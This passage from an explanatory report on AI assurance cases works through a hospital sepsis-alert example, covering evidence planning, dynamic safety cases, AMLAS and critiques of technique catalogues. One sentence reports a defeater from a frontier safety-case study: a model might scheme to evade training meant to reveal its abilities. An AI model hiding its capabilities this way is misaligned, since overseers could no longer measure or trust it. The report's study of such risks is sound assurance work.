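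Suppose a study finds that red teams miss most blind spots in clinical tools. The hospital would proceed as follows:

1. It puts a cross through the red-team report in the diagram.
2. It follows the links upwards to every claim that relies on the report, and from there towards the top claim.
3. At each claim, it decides whether the remaining evidence is enough.
4. If it isn't, the hospital finds new evidence or changes the claim.
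5. It checks whether the repair has damaged anything else.

The last step matters because repairing one claim can weaken another. If the hospital narrows the claim to patients under 80, for example, the top claim about all adult wards loses part of its support, and the hospital has to repeat the process from that claim. Kelly and McDermid also warn that engineers need "detective work" to trace a change if nobody wrote down the assumptions behind a claim.

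None of this begins until someone notices the problem. Kelly and McDermid give the example of train drivers who hear a warning alarm so often that they cancel it by instinct. The safety case relied on the drivers responding, and they no longer do, even though the alarm itself hasn't changed. The hospital could detect a similar problem by checking how quickly nurses act on alerts. It could not detect a discredited technique this way, because the ward's data would look the same as before. It would have to learn of the problem from a research paper or a catalogue.

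The simplest solution would be for the case to record the catalogue entry and version behind each piece of evidence, and for the catalogue to notify everyone who cites an entry when its status changes. None of the schemes above provides this. Reuel and colleagues' records come closest, with a field for whether a model or benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded. Their software can't fill in this field automatically, so it relies on developers to volunteer the information.

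### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case is a safety case that its owners keep updating while the system is in use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* introduced the idea, with an example from aviation, as a way to manage safety proactively rather than after something goes wrong. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) contrast it with the traditional view, in which a case justifies approval at the design stage and having to change the argument later implies it was invalid from the start. Some earlier engineers, however, already expected changes. Kelly and McDermid thought updates were almost inevitable because the first version of a case has to rely on predictions about how people will use the system.

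The main tool is the safety performance indicator, a measurement tied to a particular claim. For the miss-rate claim, the hospital could calculate each month what share of patients diagnosed with sepsis had received no alert. If the share rose above 10%, the software holding the case would mark the claim as in doubt. Like the record review, the indicator would leave out patients whom nobody diagnosed, but it could show that the alert tool was getting worse.

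*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) adds a procedure for renewing evidence. While designing the system, engineers mark the parts of the argument that will need monitoring or that still lack evidence. After a software update or a persistent warning, they review these parts and rank them by how critical they are to safety and the cost of new evidence. They decide whether each part needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review. When the new evidence arrives, they attach it and give that part of the argument a new version number.

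Lee and colleagues offer a similar pattern for AI systems that change often. The top claim becomes "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U", and the team supports it by comparing the new version with the old one on safety tests. This suits the hospital if the vendor announces its updates. But a gradual decline can go unnoticed in a series of comparisons. If each update may raise the miss rate by up to one percentage point, a tool that starts at 6% could pass five comparisons and end up at 11%, so the hospital also needs to keep the fixed 10% limit.

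These methods could handle a discredited technique with little change, because a withdrawal notice would cast doubt on a piece of evidence just as a bad monthly figure would. But few people use them yet. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the 112 studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. Many safety cases also failed to specify how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence should be. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which applies the idea to robots that work alongside people, describes practical applications as scarce.

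AI could make the task both more urgent and harder. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional cases assume a fairly stable system, a stable body of evidence and changes that people manage. An AI agent's prompts and tools may change faster than people can revise the case, and AI software may select or summarise the evidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for rules on when experience in use should strengthen, challenge or invalidate a claim. Until such rules exist, a dynamic case can alert its owners to a change, but people still have to decide what the change means.

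### Would anyone read or maintain longer entries?

One objection to an eleven-field entry is that few people would read it and fewer would maintain it. Sokol and Flach admit that their fact sheets take a lot of time and labour to complete. Reuel and colleagues observe that people have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. They also found that the information available about the median benchmark covered only 10.7% of their own list of fields.

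The Institute's 121 techniques serve almost two goals each on average, so a separate entry for each use would mean more than 200 entries. If a reviewer spent two hours a year on each, the work would take more than 400 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work. A detailed entry that is out of date may also do more harm than a short one, because the detail makes it look reliable.

Sokol and Flach reply that people can complete a fact sheet gradually, that anyone familiar with the method can help, and that readers can use as much of it as they want. They also compare fact sheets to the checklists that prevent surgical teams from leaving tools inside patients. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a surgical team goes through its checklist during every operation, while nobody has to consult a fact sheet before using LIME. It would be closer if a regulator or hospital board required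 authors to address the field on unsupported claims whenever they cite a technique.

Reuel and colleagues propose having software collect the information and show different readers different parts of it. This should work well for already published facts, such as the size of a benchmark, but it is less promising for the fields that matter most to an assurance case. Software can't collect a list of unsupported claims or shared weaknesses if nobody has written one, and if a language model produced the list, the same experts whose time is scarce would need to check it.

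A better compromise is to vary the length. Every entry could begin with four short fields that fit on half a page: the artefact, the claim it directly supports, the claims people wrongly use it for, and the date of the last review. The other seven could follow for readers who are considering using the technique, with "unknown" written wherever nobody has the answer. Writing "unknown" under the evidence that a technique works would warn readers who might not think to ask if the field were missing.

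Maintainers could also review the most-cited entries first. If 30 assurance cases cite the entry on red teaming and none cites the entry on an obscure fairness metric, an error in the red teaming entry could affect 30 systems. Maintainers can set this order only if the catalogue records which cases cite each entry, and they would need the same record to send out withdrawal notices.

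## How does a team get from a claim to sufficient evidence?

To turn its claims about the sepsis tool into a case that a reviewer could accept, the hospital has to word each claim precisely, look for reasons it could be false, choose and plan tests, and write the argument. All figures in this example are invented.

### Wording the claim

Testers could interpret the claim "The tool misses fewer than 10% of sepsis cases" differently. One might accept an alert at any time before the patient goes home, while another might want it within an hour. The hospital therefore makes the claim more specific by stating that version 4.2 of the tool, at its standard threshold, misses fewer than 10% of sepsis cases on its adult wards. A case counts as sepsis if two clinicians agree that it meets the hospital's written definition, and as missed if the tool gives no alert within three hours of the first signs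 in the notes. The hospital adds a second claim that at least one alert in five is correct, because a tool could meet the first claim by raising an alert for every patient.

The 10% limit also needs a reason. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives three sources for such limits: the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the views of people who know the setting. The hospital uses the first. Its nurses' paper chart misses about 15% of cases, so a 10% limit would be a clear improvement.

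### Looking for ways to be wrong

Before choosing a test, the hospital lists what could make the claim false or a good result misleading.

| Doubt | Response |
|---|---|
| Doctors do not diagnose every case | Two clinicians read the notes of everyone who received antibiotics for a suspected infection, went to intensive care or died |
| Clinicians who see the alerts might be swayed by them | Hide the alerts from them |
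| The clinicians disagree | They discuss the case until they agree |
| The vendor updates the tool during the test | Freeze the version by contract, and start again if it changes |
| The tool does worse in winter | Repeat the check in January |
| Staff change their habits once they can see alerts | Monitor the miss rate after launch |

How clinicians resolve disagreements over labels can matter a lot. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three eye specialists labelled images. When the researchers replaced majority-vote labels with labels the specialists had agreed on through adjudication, the same model's errors fell by 30% in relative terms.

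The first doubt is the hardest to remove. Suppose 20,000 patients pass through the wards during the test and the clinicians read 3,000 sets of notes. They could also check a random 1,000 of the other 17,000 patients. If they found no sepsis, the rate could still be up to 0.3% by the rule of three, or about 50 unseen cases, and the tool might have missed them all. The hospital therefore relies on the clinical argument that few patients with sepsis recover without antibiotics or intensive care, and records this as an assumption that a reviewer can challenge.

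### Choosing a technique

Suppose a search of the Alan Turing Institute's catalogue returns SHAP, equalised odds and red teaming, and the hospital's staff add three ideas. The hospital records a decision on each of the six for the miss-rate claim.

| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Reject | It describes what drove an estimate, not whether the patient had sepsis |
| Equalised odds | Reject, but keep the counts behind it | It compares groups with each other, not with the 10% limit |
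| Red teaming | Reject here, but use it to look for blind spots | Testers do not invent patients in the proportions that occur on the wards |
| The vendor's test | Use it to decide whether a trial is worthwhile | The vendor chose the hospitals |
| Review of last year's records | Use it as a rehearsal | It leaves out undiagnosed cases, but can expose problems with the definitions and software |
| Silent run | Accept | It counts misses among this hospital's patients, with the version it will use |

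A record of which techniques the team rejected, and why, is useful. A reviewer can see why the case contains no SHAP plots, and the team can return to the entry on red-teaming when it examines a different claim.

### Planning the run

About 2% of patients develop sepsis, so a five-month run with 20,000 patients should yield 400 cases. The hospital sets the pass mark in advance at no more than 29 misses in 400, which keeps the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate below 10%. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% would pass about 98% of the time, but one with a true miss rate of 7% would pass less than two thirds of the time, even though it also satisfies the claim.

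From the same calculation, the hospital knows before it starts that the run probably won't settle the claim about patients on immune-suppressing drugs. About 40 of the 400 cases will be in this group, so the bound falls below 10% only if the tool misses none of them. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% would do that about 13% of the time. The hospital goes ahead because the overall result is still useful, but it lists the group separately in the plan so that nobody can accuse it of singling the group out after seeing the results.

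Other groups raise a similar difficulty. If four groups each had an 80% chance of passing and their results were independent, all four would pass only 41% of the time. A hospital that wants a claim about every group has to plan for far more cases than it would for an overall claim.

### From the result to the claim

The tool misses 20 of the 400 cases. The exact upper bound is the value of p at which 20 or fewer misses would have only a 5% chance:

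Σ C(400, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over k from 0 to 20

Here C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 400 cases the tool misses. The table gives the solution for all patients and for the two groups.

| Patients | Cases | Misses | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 20 | 5% | About 7% |
| Not on immune-suppressing drugs | 360 | 16 | 4.4% | About 7% |
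| On immune-suppressing drugs | 40 | 4 | 10% | About 21% |

The tool also raised alerts for 1,520 patients, 380 of whom had sepsis. One alert in four was correct, better than the limit of one in five.

The hospital files the log of alerts, the clinicians' judgements (including the cases they had to discuss), the list of patients whose notes they read, the analysis and the version of the catalogue entry it used. It then writes the argument for the miss-rate claim:

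1. Version 4.2 gave no timely alert in 20 of 400 sepsis cases on the adult wards between March and July. The log and the clinicians' judgements support this measured claim.
2. If the cases are independent and typical of those months, the miss rate was below about 7%, with 95% confidence.
3. If the tool works as well in winter, and the patients whose notes nobody read included almost no sepsis, the miss rate over the whole year is below 10%.
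4. If visible alerts do not change what staff measure and record, the rate will stay below 10% when the tool is in use.

A reviewer should question the conditions in steps 2 to 4 most closely. The silent run cannot support the last of these, because staff never saw an alert. Once staff see alerts, they may order blood tests earlier, which would change the data the tool receives.

The hospital can also work out how wrong an assumption would have to be to matter. If clinicians had overlooked ten cases and the tool had missed them all, the result would be 30 misses in 410, and the bound would still be just below 10%. An eleventh such case would push it above 10%. A reviewer can then ask whether eleven overlooked cases are plausible, which is easier to answer than whether the clinicians found "enough" cases.

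### When one group is unsupported

With four misses in 40, the true miss rate in this group could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 21%, so the result does not show that the patient-group claim is false. The hospital could respond in three ways.

The hospital could collect more data by testing 200 new cases and accepting up to 12 misses, as in the earlier plan. At eight cases a month, this would take just over two years. It could ask other hospitals to join, but would then need to argue that their patients are similar. It should not extend the first run and stop as soon as the bound falls below 10%, because each extra check gives a bad tool another chance to pass by luck.

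The team could **narrow the claim** to patients who are not on these drugs, for whom the data support a limit of 10%. But the narrower claim would not cover one sepsis case in ten, so the top claim would lose part of its support.

The hospital could restrict the tool's use by switching it off for patients on these drugs and keeping them on the paper chart. The top claim would then cover only the patients for whom there is evidence. The restriction needs its own evidence, such as a check that the pharmacy record identifies every patient on these drugs.

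Restricting the tool's use could harm patients whose drugs mask a fever. The chart misses about 15% of all cases and may miss a larger share in this group. If the tool misses 10% of their cases, switching it off would leave them less safe. The hospital decides to show the alerts for these patients and keep using the chart as well. The claim for this group is now that the tool and chart together miss no more cases than the chart alone. This holds as long as nurses keep filling in the chart as carefully as before, which the hospital can audit.

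### Why a plot cannot support the override claim

For the override claim, the vendor offers SHAP plots as evidence, since each alert comes with a chart of the inputs behind it.

Suppose a patient has just had a seizure, which can temporarily raise blood lactate. The tool raises an alert, and the plot correctly attributes 20 points of the risk estimate to lactate. The doctor has to know about the seizure to recognise that the alert is wrong, but the seizure is not among the tool's inputs. The plot may make the alert more convincing. The plot would look the same whether doctors overrode or obeyed such alerts, so its likelihood ratio for the override claim is 1.

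Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to consider human oversight when setting requirements for a machine-learning component, along with problems such as automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In their cancer-screening example, it matters how much an independent clinician scrutinises the system's output. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch wrong alerts therefore has to find out how often they catch them.

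The hospital first makes the claim precise by specifying that clinicians override at least 80% of wrong alerts and act on at least 95% of correct ones. Without the second threshold, clinicians who ignored every alert would satisfy the claim. The hospital then runs a simulated shift with 40 clinicians, each of whom sees five wrong alerts and five correct ones among other patients. Half of the clinicians also see the SHAP plots.

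The clinicians act on nearly all of the correct alerts but override only 150 of the 200 wrong ones, or 75%, so the claim is unsupported. The group with plots overrides 65 of 100 wrong alerts, and the group without them overrides 85 of 100. The evidence that the plots do harm is weaker than it looks, because only 40 people made the 200 decisions. In the most extreme case, each clinician overrides either all five wrong alerts or none. Then 7 of the 20 clinicians with plots override none, compared with 3 of the 20 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

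The average would also hide a danger to patients. If ten clinicians never override an alert, their patients have no protection from wrong alerts, however careful the other 30 clinicians are. The hospital decides to revise the training and the wording of the alerts, then repeat the study with different clinicians. It keeps the plots for investigating faults in the tool.

### What AMLAS asks for at each stage

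The hospital started with a finished product, but AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) runs alongside development. Hawkins and colleagues at York created the method, which has six stages. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a reusable argument pattern, and the completed patterns together form the safety case for the machine-learning component.

| Stage | Main evidence required | Example for the sepsis tool |
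|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its setting and the component; the safety requirements that fall on the component | Who else might notice sepsis if the tool misses it |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness; results of validating them | The 10% limit, and what should happen when a blood result is missing |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; three separate data sets; a log of how the team produced them; validation results | Enough patients on immune-suppressing drugs in the training records |
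| 4. Learning | The model and the results of tests during development | The vendor's development tests |
| 5. Verification | Results against each requirement, on data the model did not learn from | The vendor's final test |
| 6. Deployment | Results of tests after integration into the wider system | The silent run |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian-detection component used in automatic braking, puts the total at 34 pieces of evidence. Most of the evidence for stages 3 to 5 would have to come from the sepsis tool's vendor. The hospital could use the table as a list of what to request before buying, because a silent run can reveal that the tool does badly in one group but not that the training data included hardly anyone from that group.

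In stage 3, the team has to specify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the need for balance with DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. A requirement for balance between the sexes would have exposed the imbalance before training.

Stage 2 is perhaps the most difficult, because the team has to translate a statement about safety into something it can measure on a model. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through an example in which a car has to recognise stop signs. At the level of the component, they require that:

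- the detector finds a stop sign in 95% of video frames when the car is within 80 metres of it
- it reports a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames
- it places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position

They combine these into one requirement for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score reflects how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The model must also reach that score in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden.

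A single score is convenient for developers, but two models with the same score could make different mistakes. Missing a stop sign, for example, is a different hazard from braking for one that isn't there. Paterson and colleagues accept that the team must show that a model with an acceptable score meets all three original requirements. Hawkins and colleagues also warn against relying too much on any single measure. The hospital would likewise learn little about missed cases from an overall accuracy figure, because 98% of its patients do not have sepsis.

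AMLAS specifies what evidence is needed and where it fits in the argument, but often leaves the choice of technique open. For example, it names expert review and simulation as the usual ways to validate requirements. A team could therefore use AMLAS to identify what it needs to establish and a catalogue to find a method.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. It depends on the component's safety requirements already being right, so a flawless AMLAS case could still rest on a badly chosen limit. The override claim therefore also needs support from the case for the wider system. AMLAS focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models from their main concern. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the six stages to systems that learn from rewards.

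### When does a second result help?

On the earlier figures, passing the silent run has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and raises the probability of the miss-rate claim from 0.5 to 0.90, which leaves the hospital with some doubt. Passing a second, independent test that discriminates equally well would multiply the odds by 9.5 again, to about 90 to 1, raising the probability to 0.99.

The value of the second test depends on how many bad tools that passed the first would also pass the second.

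| Bad tools that passed the first test and would pass the second | Likelihood ratio of the second pass | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the tests are independent) | 9.5 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| All (the tests share every error) | 1 | 0.90 |

In the last row, any tool that passed the first test, good or bad, would be certain to pass the second, so the hospital learns nothing from the second pass. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett, Fox and colleagues, puts the same idea in terms of surprise. A second result adds most when it would be surprising given the first result alone, but unsurprising if the claim were also true.

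The hospital could repeat the silent run with the same two clinicians and the same definition of sepsis. This would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but if the clinicians overlooked an unusual form of sepsis the first time, they will overlook it again. A test in which outside clinicians invent difficult patient cases might be weaker evidence on its own but add more to the first run than a repeat would, because it would probably fail for different reasons.

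Treating related results as independent can make a system look far safer than it is. The car that Paterson and colleagues describe records each stop sign in many frames. If the detector missed 5% of frames independently, it would miss three in a row once in 8,000 times. But fog that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next two.

In safety engineering, a multi-legged argument reaches the same claim by two routes. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, modelled an argument with one leg based on testing and another on software verification. In one plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the remaining doubt to a third. They also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when its evidence is entirely favourable.

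This could happen in the hospital. Suppose a second silent run finds no misses in 400 cases. A tool that misses 5% of cases would almost never produce that result, so the hospital might suspect that the clinicians saw the alerts and based their sepsis diagnoses on them. If the same clinicians judged the first run, its result would be doubtful too. A team should therefore consider what a second result implies about both the claim and the assumptions behind the first result.

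### Adding up the whole case

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of an existing template, Goemans and colleagues' inability argument about cyberattacks. They added a hypothetical claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim breaks down into detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and shutting the model down within one.

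Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the evidence for these steps, and between 0.7 and 0.9 to the four supporting assumptions. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine these numbers. The product method multiplies them, which assumes that they are independent, and gives 0.17. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts every doubt from 1 to find a lower bound. The doubts here add up to 1.5, so the result is negative, and Barrett and colleagues treat it as 0.

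These figures are low partly because the inputs are doubtful, but also because every extra claim that is less than certain lowers the total. A careful case with many small steps can therefore score worse than a careless one with few. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result upwards to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the same budget and staff may support all three steps.

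The calculation was more useful for deciding what to investigate. One defeater was that past attacks had gone undetected for weeks. Another was that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Under the illustrative figures, refuting the first would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, and refuting the second would raise it only to 0.20. The first defeater still takes priority when Barrett and colleagues combine this gain with the probability that a defeater is correct and the effort of investigating it.

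Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the inputs less subjective. They gave 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini various professional roles and had this panel revise its estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, they found the panel better calibrated than the forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. For seven of the eight defeaters in the template, the panel's estimates of the chance that the defeater was correct ranged from 62% to 73%. The estimate was 19% for the eighth, which was that a model might scheme and get around the training meant to reveal its abilities.

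Barrett and colleagues found that the panel's estimates varied little when they repeated the procedure, and they count this in its favour. But the 50 "experts" are one model and probably share most of their errors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different training. Success on general forecasting questions also doesn't establish that the model can judge doubts about a safety case.

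### What practitioners rely on

Professionals who write assurance cases mostly avoid such calculations. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* The interviewees averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, in industries such as cars, defence and aviation.

| Method or opinion | Practitioners, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Use review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
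| Use defeaters | 12 |
| Use checklists | 9 |
| Examine each step of the argument systematically | 5 |
| Have used a quantitative method on a real system | 2 |
| Have a negative opinion of quantitative methods | 13 |
| Have a positive opinion of quantitative methods | 1 |

One participant's team had written safety cases for several releases of a product before it tried looking for defeaters. It then found about 25 problems it had never noticed, around 12 of which it could not easily fix. Participants said a weakness of this method is that nobody knows when to stop looking. One participant also thought that people trusted review too much.

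Participants objected to numbers for practical reasons. They doubted that anyone could reliably turn a complicated judgement into a figure, or defend that figure to a regulator. Some feared that a baseless number was worse than none, because people outside the field might trust it. Producing the numbers also takes considerable work. Diemert and colleagues note that one method needs four inputs for each item at the bottom of the argument, and that an industrial case can have about 500 elements.

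However, these opinions rest on little direct experience. Of the 13 people with a negative view, 11 knew of quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system. Two participants had used one; one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The interviews are therefore good evidence of why practitioners don't adopt these methods, but weak evidence that the methods fail or that review works. Everyone can use review without anyone having measured how many errors it catches. Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, and warn that the results may not represent the whole field.

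The hospital can follow the practitioners and still use its numbers. The 7% bound summarises 400 observed cases, but a single probability for the top claim would mostly reflect opinions about winter, unread notes and staff habits. The hospital therefore reports the bound, states its assumptions about those subjects in words, and asks a clinician and a statistician from outside the hospital to challenge each step. These reviewers cannot approve the case yet because the override claim still lacks support.

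## Do catalogues improve assurance or create false confidence?

A catalogue might lead the hospital to a test it had never heard of, but it might also give the hospital a seemingly good reason to rely on a method that doesn't fit its claim. Researchers have documented the gaps in knowledge that catalogues are meant to fill and the unsuitable methods that some catalogues list. They know much less about what people do after consulting one.

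### What organisations don't know

The British government launched its portfolio of techniques after research in industry. *From principles to practice* (2023), an announcement by CDEI, the government unit that compiled the portfolio, reports that people who wanted to assure their AI systems often did not know which techniques existed or how to apply them. CDEI called this lack of knowledge and skills a key barrier to assurance.

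DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) gives an idea of where the gaps are. It includes an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. The table shows the share familiar with each technique.

| Technique | Familiar |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
| Model cards (short documents on a model's uses and limits) | 37% |
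| Red teaming | 35% |

Companies assessed risks and audited compliance long before they used AI, so the high figures may be weak evidence about AI in particular. Familiarity is also a low standard, because a manager who has heard of red teaming may still mistakenly believe that 300 failed attacks put a limit on an attacker's success rate.

A shared catalogue entry can correct a misunderstanding of a method for everyone who reads it. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, describe a survey of data scientists who used software based on SHAP. Many could not accurately describe what the scores meant, and some trusted the software anyway because it was popular. A list of SHAP's limits might have helped them, but a list of methods would not have, because they already knew SHAP existed. The Alan Turing Institute's entry on SHAP gives four limits that someone who learns the method from a software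 tutorial might never see.

### The World Privacy Forum's review

Kaye and Dixon mainly wanted to know whether official guidance relies on methods that researchers have criticised. Their review for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, covered more than 30 tools and related projects. Eighteen of these, all from governments and multilateral organisations, met their definition of an AI governance tool, which covers anything from a questionnaire to software if it helps people map, measure or manage an AI system's risks.

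Seven of the 18 tools, or 39%, mention, recommend or incorporate at least one of three methods: SHAP, LIME, and fairness measures based on the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on hiring. The three methods were selected using research published between 2017 and 2023.

| Tool | Criticised methods | How they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's bidding terms for public AI projects | LIME | A possible way to explain a model |
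| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | Shapley values | A detailed workbook section |
| India's approach document on responsible AI | SHAP, LIME | A mention |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore's fairness methodology | Four-fifths rule and two software packages that use it; SHAP and LIME in an earlier document | Commonly used options, with a warning that explanation methods may introduce bias |
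| Singapore's AI Verify | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | Part of the software |
| US Government Accountability Office's framework | AI Fairness 360 | An example of guidance |
| OECD's catalogue | All three | 15 entries |

Six of the seven cite SHAP, LIME or Shapley values. Kaye and Dixon's text attributes all six to national governments, but their table lists two of them under multilateral organisations. In the OECD's catalogue, 12 of the 15 entries concern SHAP, LIME or related methods, and the other three are fairness packages that use the four-fifths rule. SHAP and LIME each appear twice, so the catalogue contains fewer methods than entries.

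The 39% figure includes tools that merely mentioned a criticised method. Andrews's *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, written for an association of privacy professionals, therefore overstates the review's finding when it reports that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws". AI Fairness 360, for example, offers several algorithms, and Kaye and Dixon object to one of them. By the same standard, the Alan Turing Institute's entry on SHAP would count against it despite the four warnings, while a questionnaire that named no methods would pass.

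Kaye and Dixon did not investigate whether using these tools had led anyone to a wrong conclusion. Their review is good evidence that criticised methods have spread through official guidance on several continents, but weak evidence of how much harm this has done.

### A hiring rule in a hospital

The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 US guidelines on how employers select staff. An employer compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. Suppose a company hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants. The ratio of the rates is 30% / 50%, or 0.6. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that the selection process harms the group with the lower rate.

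Even in hiring, the rule is only a first check. Under the guidelines, a difference small enough to pass may still be evidence of harm, and one large enough to fail may not be. The number of applicants matters, for instance. If a company hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is again 0.6, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, which passes, but chance could hardly explain the gap. In June 2023, the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission cautioned employers against relying solely on the 80% threshold.

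Programmers have nevertheless built the threshold into general-purpose fairness software. Kaye and Dixon found that it underlies Aequitas (a University of Chicago package), BlackBoxAuditing, and the AI Fairness 360 algorithm meant to remove unequal effects. They note that it is unclear how many users know where the 80% figure comes from, or would still use the software outside American hiring if they did.

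The rule makes some sense in hiring because every applicant wants the job, so a lower selection rate is a disadvantage. But a sepsis alert benefits only patients who have sepsis. The perfect tool described earlier raised alerts for 10% of one group of 1,000 patients and 2% of another, because those were the shares of patients with sepsis. The ratio of those rates is 0.2, far below the rule's threshold of 0.8. To meet the threshold, the hospital would have to raise 60 false alarms in the second group or withhold alerts from 75 patients with sepsis in the first.

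The rule can also approve a tool that the hospital should worry about. Suppose the hospital applies the rule to the share of sepsis cases that the tool catches. In the first example, the tool caught 80% of cases among patients on immune-suppressing drugs and 93.3% among everyone else. The ratio is 0.86, which passes, even though the tool missed cases three times as often among patients on those drugs and the patient-group claim was false.

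### What the OECD changed

Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation was aware of the concerns in the review and agreed with them. She said the OECD could not vet every tool and did not endorse or recommend any. It was working on a way for people to report potential problems with a tool.

The catalogue has since shrunk. Responsible AI UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025) describes it as a list of over 1,000 tools, but notes that it held 939 on 31 July 2025, after the OECD withdrew some at its latest biannual review. The OECD removes tools after two years without an update. This clears out abandoned projects, but a popular fairness package can stay as long as its developers keep updating it, however often people misuse it. In its account of how it maintains the catalogue, the OECD invites users to share their experience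 of a tool but does not mention a procedure for reporting a fault.

The OECD also still relies on its general disclaimer. The disclaimer is honest, but it applies equally to the best and worst entries, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Readers may give it little weight. In focus groups with 35 members of the public, DSIT found that people used shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark to judge whether a technology was trustworthy. If busy professionals do the same, the OECD's name could influence them more than the disclaimer.

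### Little evidence of use or effect

A paper from Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme, criticises the OECD's catalogue for listing tools without assessing their relevance or effectiveness. The paper came out of an online workshop in April 2025 with people from government, industry and projects that develop toolkits. It also finds little evidence that any of the tools are widely used, and warns of a "side industry of superficial compliance" in which organisations claim to be responsible without changing much.

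CDEI had concluded that organisations lacked knowledge of the techniques. The workshop produced several other explanations for the low uptake:

- Many toolkits seem to do the same thing, and users don't know how to choose.
- Developers often design toolkits without much input from the people who will use them.
- Small companies lack the time, money and expertise.
- Companies expect the law or the technology to change and make a toolkit obsolete.

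A longer catalogue could help people who have never heard of red teaming, but it could make the choice harder for those who already face too many similar options. Both problems probably exist, since a company can be unaware of red teaming and still have found five competing bias checklists. A single workshop whose attendees included people who make toolkits can't settle which problem is more common.

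Responsible Ai UK describes one small study in which researchers gave managers at Kainos, a technology company, cards with questions about 16 aspects of responsible innovation and surveyed them weekly for eight weeks. The managers generally liked the cards, which prompted their teams to ask whether AI was the right tool for a job. Their main worries were the extra time and how clients might react. These results are encouraging, but the study measured opinions of one tool, without a comparison group, in a project that Responsible Ai UK funded.

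The paper reports a lack of empirical research on organisations that use these toolkits. Its workshop, DSIT's survey, and Kaye and Dixon's review do not compare the evidence chosen by teams with and without a catalogue, so they cannot show whether catalogues lead to better choices.

A small experiment could test whether catalogues improve assurance or create false confidence. Researchers could give 60 teams the same sepsis tool and claims, let half of them use a catalogue, and ask assessors who don't know which half to judge each team's proposed evidence. They would need to measure harm separately from benefit, because an average quality score could hide it. For example, the catalogue might raise the share of teams that plan a suitable test of the miss rate from 40% to 60%, but also raise the share that wrongly cite SHAP as evidence of the miss rate from 10% to 30%.

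### Collecting first and arguing later

Once a catalogue has named the software, producing artefacts takes little effort. The hospital could generate SHAP plots, fairness scores and a model card within a week, and only then ask which claims they support.

This can make evidence almost worthless even if every number is correct. Suppose a fair tool would pass any one fairness metric 90% of the time and an unfair tool 30% of the time. If the hospital chooses one metric in advance, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. If it computes ten metrics and cites only the passes, an unfair tool would have at least one pass to cite about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), assuming the results are independent. A fair tool would almost always have one too, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.03. Real fairness metrics overlap, so the effect would be smaller, but a catalogue that offers dozens of them makes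 this kind of selection easy.

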